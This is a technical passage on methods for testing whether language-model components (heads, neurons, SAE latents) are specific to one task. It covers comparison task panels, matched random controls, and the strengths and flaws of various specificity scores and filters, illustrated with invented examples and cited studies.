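A comparison panel is the set of other tasks on which a researcher scores the same components. It needs at least three kinds of task. Near tasks probably share some steps with the target task, as subtraction does with addition. Format-matched tasks have the same layout and kind of answer as the target but require different work, such as repeating the first of two numbers. Distant tasks have little in common with the target beyond being text. In this invented example, each score is the share of accuracy the model loses on a task when the experimenter removes the component.

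| Component | Addition | Subtraction (near) | Repeating a number (format-matched) | Verb agreement (distant) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Specific to addition |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | A step shared within arithmetic |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.03 | Handles numbers or the layout |
| D | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Hub |

Only the near task distinguishes A from B, only the format-matched task distinguishes B from C, and only the distant task distinguishes C from D. Even with all three tasks, C could be processing the digits or the layout. Writing the sums in words ("forty-seven plus thirty-six") would help to determine which.

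The average over a panel of comparison tasks can hide how a component's score varies between kinds of task. Suppose component B scores 0.55 on addition, 0.50 on every other kind of arithmetic, and 0.02 on everything else. On a panel of three other arithmetic tasks, its average is 0.50, only 0.05 below its score on addition, so it looks like a hub. On a panel of one other arithmetic task and three unrelated ones, its average is 0.14, which is 0.41 below its score on addition, so it looks specific to addition. Both labels are wrong, because B scores high on arithmetic in general but not on other tasks. It is safer to report the average for each kind of task separately, and to count several multiple-choice tests as one kind.

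*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) covers four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The tasks are indirect object identification; completing "from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year; continuing a sequence such as the days of the week; and variable binding, where the model reads which city each of two people lives in and then names one person's city. One of the models, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small MLPs in a layer.

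OLMoE has eight heads that mainly attend to the previous token. Removing them lowered accuracy by 6 points on years, 58 on sequences and 38 on variable binding. In each case, this lowered accuracy more than removing the five heads Xu had selected for that task. A researcher who tested only these three tasks would have called the eight heads a hub. But removing them raised accuracy by 26 points on indirect object identification. The heads seem to provide a subroutine that helps with some tasks and interferes with at least one. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general rely on such heads, but says that three tasks in one model are limited evidence for that claim.

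The 26-point rise is also a reason to keep the sign of every score. If the researcher ranked components only by the size of their effect, the eight heads would seem important on all four tasks and look like a hub again.

Researchers can easily assemble a narrow panel by accident, because the subtasks of a single behaviour seem like natural comparisons. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B in which the heads found for one subtask, inductive reasoning, were enough to keep accuracy above 90% on every other type of subtask. A researcher who compared only those subtasks would have labelled the heads general without testing them on anything except reasoning.

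### Random sets matched in size, type and layer

The usual control for an ablation, as in the necessity measure, is a random set of components. This set should contain the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, not just the same total number of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 28 of the 700 components are MLP blocks, so a random set of 60 will contain two or three on average. Each of the six circuits Li and Subramani found in that model contains at least fourteen. Matching only the total would therefore compare a circuit containing many large MLP blocks with a set made up almost entirely of heads.

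The layer of the random heads matters because later layers depend on the output of early ones. If a circuit's heads are in the first layer and the random heads are spread over the whole model, the circuit will look important even if removing any other first-layer heads would do the same damage.

Xu controlled for all three. For each task and model, Xu chose the five heads whose attention best fitted the task, replaced their outputs with averages, and did the same with ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers. Xu gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten sets for three of the four tasks, but only single figures for variable binding. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Xu also reports the ratio, which is the effect of the chosen heads divided by the mean effect of the random ones. The last column gives the difference between these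 two effects in standard deviations.

| Heads and model | Chosen heads | Random heads | Ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Inhibition heads, Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Inhibition heads, OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Year heads, Pythia | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Sequence heads, Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
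| Sequence heads, OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The ratio can mislead when its denominator happens to be close to zero. This is the main reason the name movers in OLMoE have a ratio as high as 34. The inhibition heads in Pythia have a ratio of only 7.4, yet they stand out slightly more from the spread of random results.

The sequence heads in OLMo illustrate both the need for layer matching and its limits. Removing all five causes an 81-point drop, the largest in the table. But they are all in the first layer, and removing five other heads from that layer causes an average drop of 57.5 points. The layer has only eleven other heads, so the ten random control sets also overlap a good deal. The control therefore can't establish much either way, and Xu recommends relying on heads outside the first layer for causal claims.

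A single random set would have been badly misleading. In Xu's initial runs, one random set for the sequence heads in Pythia caused a loss of 3.4 points, which made the chosen heads look eleven times as important as the random ones. The ten later sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Even ten sets are rather few, because chosen heads that were no different from random ones would do more harm than all ten sets one time in eleven. A false-positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 sets.

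A control can also be too easy to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 sets of the same number of connections, chosen at random from the whole model, and every circuit beat all 100 sets. These sets were easy to beat because randomly chosen connections may not form a path from the input to the answer.

Accuracy alone can miss an effect. Removing the year heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it reduced the model's preference for correct years over incorrect ones by 2 logits, from about 5. The weaker preference was usually still enough to produce the same answer. A component could look harmless on a comparison task in the same way, so both measures are worth recording.

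Excluding a suspect class of components in advance, instead of controlling for it, can reveal useful components in one model and discard them in another, as Xu's results for variable binding show. In Pythia, removing the five chosen heads, four of which were mainly attention sinks, raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. When Xu excluded sinks and chose again, removing the new five lowered accuracy by 16 points, so those heads did help with the task. In OLMo, where 78% of heads count as sinks, all five chosen heads were sinks, and three of them helped. Excluding sinks there produced five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by less than a point. In both models, removing the chosen heads one at a time correctly showed whether they helped.

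### Control tasks for probes

Control tasks became well known through work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the network represents parts of speech, or merely that the probe is powerful enough to learn them itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the network cannot have learned them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

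They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points. In ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, they found that probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

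The specificity gap has the same form, but it uses other tasks' circuits instead of random labels. The two controls address different errors. Random labels help detect a measurement method that would succeed on anything, and a comparison panel helps identify components that the network uses for every task.

### Different circuits with the same function

Circuit discovery is noisy, so a researcher can choose good tasks and controls and still see specificity where there is none. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. In their copying task, each prompt contained a five-word phrase, a target word, ten unrelated words and the phrase again, and the model had to supply the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The corrupted prompts replaced the second copy of the phrase with random words from the same band, so that the original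 and corrupted prompts did not differ in word rarity. They also used only lower-case words and matched word lengths across bands.

They found each of their 75 circuits by removing connections one at a time for as long as the output barely changed. They did this three times per condition in each model, using new words each time.

In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, while two circuits for the same band had an overlap of 0.39. The difference of 0.02 was statistically reliable, so frequency did affect which connections the method selected, but nearly all of the variation came from repeating the extraction. Anyone who had extracted only one circuit per band would probably have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently, because they would have had no same-band overlap for comparison.

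To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the experimenters started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly on their own band. Transfer efficiency measures this:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the connections' own condition}}$$

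In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections added 1 point. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The small advantage on the connections' own condition disappeared when the experimenters replaced missing activations with zeros, but this also lowered the larger models' accuracy so much that a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

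A null result of this kind is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also trained ten small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Six learned both rules and, according to a separate ablation test, used different components for each. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so one rule's connections did not help with the other. Anyone who reports that a component is general could include a similar test with two tasks that are known to use different parts of the network.

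A difference in circuit size can also be mistaken for a difference in what the circuits do. Circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the circuits for common words, so they did better when the words were swapped. In Pythia-1.4B, they scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. When the experimenters repeated the study with verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

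Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions per condition, or five for models with at least a billion parameters, and keeping only the connections that recur in most of them. They also warn against pooling models of different sizes. Across all five models, the share of connections common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size, but the correlation within individual models averaged 0.01.

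### Heads, neurons and SAE latents

Li and Subramani found large specificity gaps for neurons and SAE latents but almost none for heads and MLP blocks, so a test limited to these larger units may find no gap. Heads are still convenient for a first look because there are few of them, but one head can have several roles. One of the five heads that matter for comparing years in Pythia is also an induction head, which continues repeated sequences, but the model's strongest induction head is not among the five. A head's behavior on one kind of prompt is therefore not enough to predict which tasks need it.

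Choosing between neurons and latents has become harder in the past year. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers then turned to SAEs. According to Cammarata, a rater in that study could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron of a small one-layer model.

Arora and colleagues think later comparisons were biased against neurons. Researchers had often measured an MLP block's output, which already mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Scoring each neuron's own activation before the mixing made circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Latents still had a slight advantage, which disappeared when the team replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and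 removing them almost eliminated it. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions about capitals.

Several groups made stronger claims in late 2026. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He considers these numbers rough because they depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish text that activates a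 neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, although making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

The sparsity result calls for caution. inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched, and that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, once that expert is included. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow selection of tokens. In a specificity test, a neuron could likewise appear to serve only arithmetic because the router never sends its expert anything else.

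Even if the optimists are right, a clean neuron may not be task-specific. The neuron that adds "John" could matter on any task where that name might be the answer, and a neuron that only detects the end of a sentence could be a hub. The new results give us a better chance of explaining a neuron once we know from the panel which tasks depend on it.

SAE latents carry a different risk because the boundaries between units depend on a second model, the SAE. An SAE may split one concept, such as plural nouns, into separate latents for recipes and contracts. Each latent would then look specific to its own kind of text, even if the network has a single representation of plurals. A general latent may also fail to fire when a narrower one already covers the case, which would make a shared feature seem absent from a task that uses it. The usual summary measures of an SAE's quality often don't show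 whether its latents reflect anything the network learned, so training another SAE on a copy of the network with random weights provides a useful comparison. Neurons avoid these problems and require no extra training, which makes them the better default at present. Latents can serve as a check where a public SAE exists.

Small units such as neurons are so numerous that some will pass a selection threshold by chance. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand will let through about 230 neurons unrelated to the task. Researchers can guard against this by choosing neurons on one set of examples and testing them on another, as Arora and colleagues did with 300 pairs for scoring and 40 for testing.

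### A design checklist

- Write the prompt pairs so that they differ in one detail, and use the same kind of difference for every task. If no pairs exist, use a larger panel.
- Include near, format-matched and distant tasks, all of which the model can do well, and report each kind separately.
- Draw at least 19 random sets with the same number of each type of component from each layer. Treat results from the first layer as inconclusive if the random sets also do great harm.
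- Record the sign of every effect, and measure the change in logits as well as accuracy.
- Extract each circuit at least three times with fresh examples. Compare circuits for different tasks only after checking how far circuits for the same task differ.
- Run the whole procedure on two tasks that are known to use different components, to confirm that it can tell them apart.
- Score neurons as well as heads and blocks, and keep some examples back for testing.

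## Computing a specificity score and filtering the list

Scoring every component on the target task and the comparison panel gives each component a row of numbers, one per task. A specificity score combines the row into one estimate of how specific the component is to the target task. Researchers can also skip the score and remove from the list any component that ranks high on too many tasks. Some do neither, and *Tripwire* (2026), a method for finding the neurons behind refusals, criticises earlier screening for not separating safety-specific neurons from generally important ones. Altering a general neuron mislabelled as safety-specific makes the model less useful without making it safer.

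The choice of formula matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. The numbers are the percentage points of accuracy a model loses from ablating each component. The target task is refusal, where accuracy is the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The model starts above 90% on all four tasks.

| Component | Arithmetic | Translation | Refusal | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 41 | 39 |
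| B | 40 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A is an ordinary hub, C is specific to refusal, D matters for refusal and arithmetic, and E hardly matters. B is the difficult case because it matters for every task, but far more for refusal than for the others, much as cells without MTAP need PRMT5 more than other cells do.

### Target minus panel mean

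The simplest score subtracts the average loss on the other tasks from the loss on the target. If $x_t$ is the loss on the target and there are $n$ tasks in all, then

$$d = x_t - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq t} x_j$$

This gives 30 for B, 24 for C, 15 for D, 2 for E and 0.7 for A. The hub and the trivial component rank last, and B ranks first despite its general effects. The scores are easy to interpret because they are in points of accuracy. The specificity gap has a similar form, but it compares the circuits of several tasks on one task, whereas $d$ compares several tasks for one component.

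D's specificity score of 15 is too high, because removing D harms arithmetic almost as much as refusal, and the panel average does not show this. Adding nine tasks on which D scores 0 would raise its specificity score to about 20.

Drug chemists have met the same problem with kinase inhibitors. Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio (2022), in *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing*, scored 72 compounds against 442 kinases. One of their two measures has the same formula as $d$: a compound's binding strength on the target minus its mean binding strength on all other kinases. The other subtracts the mean over only the few kinases, five by default, whose binding strengths are closest to the target's. Dasatinib, a cancer drug that blocks many kinases, scores high on the first measure for many of its targets but on the second for none of them, because for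 each strong target there are other kinases it binds just as strongly.

With a panel of only three other tasks, one neighbour is enough. The closest of D's other scores is 20, so its local score is 2. The local scores for B and C are 29 and 23. A's other scores of 40 and 42 are equally close, and using either one gives a local score within a point of zero.

The difference can also mislead when accuracy can fall further on some tasks than on others. Suppose the model's accuracy had been 95% on refusal but only 42% on arithmetic, 43% on translation and 41% on sentiment. Removing B would then eliminate about 95% of the model's accuracy on each of the other three tasks and 74% of its accuracy on refusal. B would be a hub that does proportionally slightly less harm to refusal, yet $d$ would still be 30. Dividing each loss by the model's original accuracy minus the accuracy expected from guessing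 corrects this.

Small differences also need an error estimate. If each task has 100 prompts, E's score depends on only two of them. Resampling the prompts several hundred times and recomputing $d$ each time gives a range of values. If that range includes zero, the score is not evidence of specificity.

### Ratios

A ratio divides the two quantities instead of subtracting them, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to prevent division by zero:

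$$r = \frac{x_t}{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq t} x_j}$$

The ratio measures how many times more the target task depends on the component than an average task does. It is useful for comparing components of different sizes, but it depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ when the panel mean is near zero.

| $\varepsilon$ | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 24.8 | 3.1 | 200 |
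| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

With the smallest constant, E ranks first by a wide margin, although removing it reduces refusals by only two in a hundred. Even with a constant of 1, E outranks B, whose removal reduces them by 70. A constant of 10 puts E last, but a constant that large affects every component's score as much as the data does, except for the two hubs. A better method is to require a minimum effect on the target before computing any ratio.

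Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, selected neurons in Mistral 7B for various kinds of text using the ratio between each neuron's average activations on that text and on a broad reference collection. The printed formula has the reference on top, which would select the neurons least active on that text relative to the reference, so the two datasets are probably swapped. For each kind of text, they removed the top neurons until next-token prediction accuracy had dropped by about 20%.

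Removing neurons often harmed performance on related text, as expected. Removing the neurons selected for medical research papers reduced accuracy on questions about professional medicine to 65% of its original level. But removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while removing those selected for the proceedings themselves reduced it only to 78%. One explanation is that averaging over a broad reference dilutes a strong effect on any one kind of text, as the panel mean does for D.

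The experiment also included a copy of each model with random weights. In these copies, the selected neurons overlapped between categories in partly the same pattern as in the trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so some of the apparent specialisation must come from similarities between the inputs. Repeating a specificity calculation on a randomly initialised copy is a way to find out how much of it does, and takes little compute.

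### Z-scores and ranks

A z-score expresses how far the target stands out from a component's average in units of that component's own variation across tasks:

$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's losses on all $n$ tasks, including the target. B, C and E all score 1.50, D scores 0.95 and A scores 0.39. The formula discards the size of the effect, so E scores as high as B and C, the two components that matter.

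The tie occurs at 1.50 because that is the highest $z$ possible with four tasks. The target's own score raises both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which limits $z$ to $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. A researcher who applied the customary threshold of 2 to four tasks would therefore find no specific components in any network. A score above 2 requires at least six tasks, and a score above 3 requires at least eleven.

Biologists have tested the z-score on a similar problem, identifying genes that are active mainly in one tissue. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* (Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi, 2016) compared nine measures on human data from 27 tissues, then recalculated each from 1,000 random subsets of five tissues. For several measures, the five-tissue scores had an average correlation above 0.4 with the 27-tissue scores. For the z-score the correlation was negative, so it is a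 poor choice for small panels.

*SEAL* (2026) computes a z-score across the neurons in a layer rather than across tasks, so the limit above is not a problem. It takes the difference between each neuron's average activation on harmful and benign prompts, and selects neurons whose absolute difference is more than two standard deviations above the layer's mean. The rule selects about 3% of neurons, but that figure is hard to interpret because the rule would select about 4.5% even if the signed differences were normally distributed noise.

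With scores for individual prompts, a researcher can avoid averages altogether. Arora and colleagues did this within one dataset of 10,000 additions to find neurons that respond to a property of the answer, such as its last digit. Their score is the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a random example with the property, $x^+$, than on a random example without it, $x^-$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(\mathrm{attr}(x^+) > \mathrm{attr}(x^-)\big)$$

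A value of 0.5 means that the attribution carries no information about the property. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found neurons with values of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. If $x^+$ were a refusal prompt and $x^-$ a prompt from another task, B could score close to 1 despite high scores on other tasks, as long as its scores on refusal were higher. A tiny but consistent effect would also score close to 1, so this measure also needs a minimum effect size.

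### Inverse-frequency weights

Search engines give less weight to a word that occurs in almost every document, since it does little to distinguish one from another. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applied the same idea to neurons in an early method called QRNCA. For each question, they collected the neurons whose attribution score was at least a fifth of the highest, which they call a cluster. They then multiplied each neuron's attribution score $a$ by a weight:

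$$\text{score} = a \times \log\frac{N}{k+1}$$

$N$ is the number of clusters and $k$ is the number that contain the neuron. A neuron in few clusters gets a large weight, while a neuron that appears in every cluster gets a slightly negative weight because $k + 1$ is then larger than $N$.

To apply the formula to the example, treat each task as one cluster and include every component that costs at least 10 points.

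| Component | Clusters | Weight | Loss on refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.69 | 25 | 17.3 |
| D | 2 | 0.29 | 22 | 6.3 |
| A | 4 | −0.22 | 41 | −9.1 |
| B | 4 | −0.22 | 70 | −15.6 |

E is in no cluster, so it drops out, which is an improvement on the ratio. But B ranks last, below the ordinary hub, because a negative weight turns its large effect on refusal into a large penalty. With hundreds of clusters, the weight for a universal component is almost zero, so A and B would be indistinguishable. In both cases, the formula counts the tasks on which a component passes the cutoff but does not account for how far above the cutoff it is.

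Another problem is that QRNCA counts questions rather than tasks. One of its datasets has 552 questions, 100 of them on biology. A neuron that matters for every biology question and nothing else gets a weight of $\log(552/101) = 1.7$, while one that matters for a single question gets $\log(552/2) = 5.6$. This weighting suits QRNCA's aim of finding where a model stores a particular fact, but it is backwards for finding neurons specific to biology. Counting each task once, as the adaptive daisy model does with cancer types, solves the problem.

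Chen and colleagues also used a cruder filter. They took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question and deleted those present in more than 30% of clusters, which left 12 to 17 on average. The deleted neurons tended to promote punctuation, words such as "and", or option letters such as "B" and "C". The option-letter neurons probably recurred because every question was multiple-choice.

The table shows the effect of doubling the activations of the neurons in Llama-2-7B (boosting) or setting them to zero (suppressing). Each value is the average change in the probability of the right answer on the question itself, divided by the change on unrelated questions.

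| Method | Subjects, boost | Subjects, suppress | Languages, boost | Languages, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Without inverse-frequency weight | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| With the weight, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Both steps helped, and deleting common neurons contributed most of the improvement. But the measure is a ratio, and removing neurons that affect every question shrinks its denominator. Another test measures how often the intervention flipped the model's answer and excludes unrelated questions. On the subject questions, boosting QRNCA's neurons flipped 12.6% of answers, compared with 1.4% for an older method with neither filter. On the language questions, the figures were 16.6% and 14.3%, a small difference given that the older method's ratio there was only 6.7. The higher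 ratio after boosting for languages therefore probably comes more from smaller side effects than from a stronger effect on the answer.

### Set differences

The most common filter in practice is a set difference. A researcher lists the components above some cutoff on each task, then subtracts from the target's list $S_t$ those that also appear on other lists. The strict version removes anything on any other list, and the lenient version removes only what is on every list:

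$$\text{strict: } S_t \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq t} S_j \qquad\qquad \text{lenient: } S_t \setminus \bigcap_{j \neq t} S_j$$

With a cutoff of 10 points, the refusal list contains A, B, C and D. The strict filter keeps only C, and the lenient filter keeps C and D. Both discard B, which has the largest refusal-specific effect of all five components. Raising the cutoff to 21 points lets D pass the strict filter too, because its loss of 22 on refusal still exceeds the cutoff but its loss of 20 on arithmetic no longer does.

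Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, used the lenient version on seven tasks in seven models. Three tasks were legal questions from different jurisdictions, and the others covered mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task they ranked neurons by activation times gradient and kept the top 0.5%. Then they removed the neurons that appeared on all seven lists.

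| Model | Neurons per list | On all seven lists | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |

Before filtering, silencing one task's neurons in the two Qwen models reduced accuracy to near zero on almost every task. After filtering, accuracy fell mainly on the task the neurons came from. Filtering removed only 316 neurons from the list in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that a few hubs in an otherwise task-specific list can cause most of the accuracy loss on other tasks.

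Filtering shortens the lists, which may itself reduce the harm, but this is unlikely to fully explain the filter's effect. When Onami and colleagues kept the top 0.3% instead of the top 0.5%, some lists looked specific without any filter, such as those for physical common sense in both Qwen models. But the 0.3% lists are 40% shorter, whereas the filter shortened the Qwen lists by only 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods shorten the lists by about the same amount. The filter made the damage there mostly task-specific, but Onami and colleagues name no list in that model that became specific through shortening alone. Its mathematics list was already specific at 0.5%, before any filtering. A direct control would remove the same number of neurons with equally high scores that are not on all seven lists.

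The low starting accuracy of some models is a more serious concern. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models whose neurons looked specific even before filtering, got 5% on the medical questions and 11% on physical common sense, where guessing between the two answers would get 50%. The model was probably giving answers in a form the scoring did not accept. Silencing random neurons raised its physical common sense score to 39%. Gemma 4 E4B, another of the three, scored below 1% on the same test. As with Gemma 2 2B on the Boolean questions, an ablation had almost no accuracy to remove, so part of the apparent specificity in these models is an artefact.

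Set differences also magnify noise, since a neuron just above the cutoff on one task and just below it on another counts as specific to the first. *SelectInfer* (2026) listed the 40% most active neurons for separate batches of ten prompts and found that lists for the same task overlapped by 59% to 70% on average, compared with 24% to 26% for different tasks. The lists do differ by task, but a good part of any single list would change with a new batch of prompts. It is safer to keep only the neurons that recur across batches before subtracting.

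### What a filter removes

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the drawbacks of filtering. It applies a method called NeuronLLM to four language tasks to find neurons that support a task and neurons that inhibit it. To impair the model, the experimenters silence the supporting neurons and double the activity of the inhibiting ones. They call a neuron common if it is on the lists of more than one task, which is a broader definition than the legal study's. In the invented example, filtering out common neurons by this definition would remove D as well as A and B.

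The table compares altering 100 neurons from a task's own unfiltered list with altering 100 common neurons. Each figure is the share of the model's original accuracy lost, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Task's own neurons | Common neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.5% |

In Baichuan, altering the common neurons did almost as much harm as altering the task-specific ones, so deleting them from the list would remove much of what the method had found. The remaining neurons mostly affected their own task, as intended, but more of them had to be altered to have an effect. In LLaMA 2 7B, altering 100 unfiltered neurons to improve the model raised the number of questions it reliably got right by 28% for commonsense reasoning and 46% for sentiment. With task-specific neurons, Li and colleagues used 500 to reach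 28% for commonsense reasoning and 1,200 to reach 30% for sentiment. They also found that neurons that helped with one of these tasks could harm the other, much like the previous-token heads in OLMoE.

A filter can also consist of a few deletions by hand. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons, each in a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, from their circuits for questions about state capitals. These neurons had appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and Arora and colleagues reasoned that always-active neurons do not seem to provide useful task-specific information. That is plausible, particularly without partner prompts to cancel constant activity, but an always-active neuron can still vary in strength between prompts, and that variation might carry information. Arora and colleagues published each neuron's layer and number, so anyone can restore the 12 and check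 whether the circuits explain the model's answers any better.

Safety researchers also use set differences. For example, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) subtracts a "utility region" from a "safety region". If a refusal mechanism contains a component like B, subtraction will remove that component no matter how carefully the researcher chooses the cutoff for the target.

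### Concentration indices

Economists measure how unequally a country distributes its income, and biologists and chemists use similar indices to measure how unevenly a gene's activity is spread over tissues or a drug's effect over proteins. Three common ones are the Gini coefficient, entropy and tau. *SPECS*, a method for finding tissue-specific genes, sets out their formulas side by side. Applied to a component's losses on $n$ tasks, they are

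$$G = \frac{n+1}{n} - \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n+1-i)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{\max_j x_j}\right)$$

Calculating the Gini coefficient requires sorting the losses in ascending order. Entropy is highest when all tasks depend on the component equally. To put the three measures on one scale, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi multiply $G$ by $n/(n-1)$ and replace $H$ with $1 - H/\log_2 n$, so that each score runs from 0 (evenly spread across tasks) to 1 (confined to one task).

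| Component | Gini | Entropy | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three give the same ranking, with E first and B next to last. Entropy barely distinguishes B from the hub. Tau separates them better because it compares the value for every task with the highest value, which is also one reason to prefer it for networks. In the tissue benchmark, tau was best at recognising genes with known tissue-specific functions. But the choice between tau and Gini may not matter much. *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two across 18,234 human genes.

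E's perfect score reflects a weakness of all nine measures in the benchmark: genes with lower average activity tended to look more specific. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi also found that the choice of tissues mattered. The small subsets that agreed best with the full set all included the testis, which has more specific genes than any other tissue. A panel of tasks could have the same problem if it left out the task with the most dedicated components.

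Concentration indices have three further limits. They need non-negative numbers, so they cannot handle a component whose removal improves some tasks unless the researcher discards the sign. They also depend on the strength of the intervention. According to *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research*, a compound's Gini coefficient may change with its concentration, since a higher dose blocks more kinases. Similarly, halving a component's output could give a different index from deleting it. Finally, the indices ignore which target is affected, as Wang and colleagues point out for compounds. If C's scores on refusal and sentiment were swapped, C would be specific to sentiment, but its Gini coefficient would still be 0.90.

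*SPECS* describes a score that solves the last problem by comparing the shares $p_i$ with an ideal pattern in which only the chosen tissue is active. If we replace tissues with tasks and choose refusal, C scores 0.76, D 0.45, B 0.35 and A 0.26. E still scores 1 because its shares match the ideal exactly.

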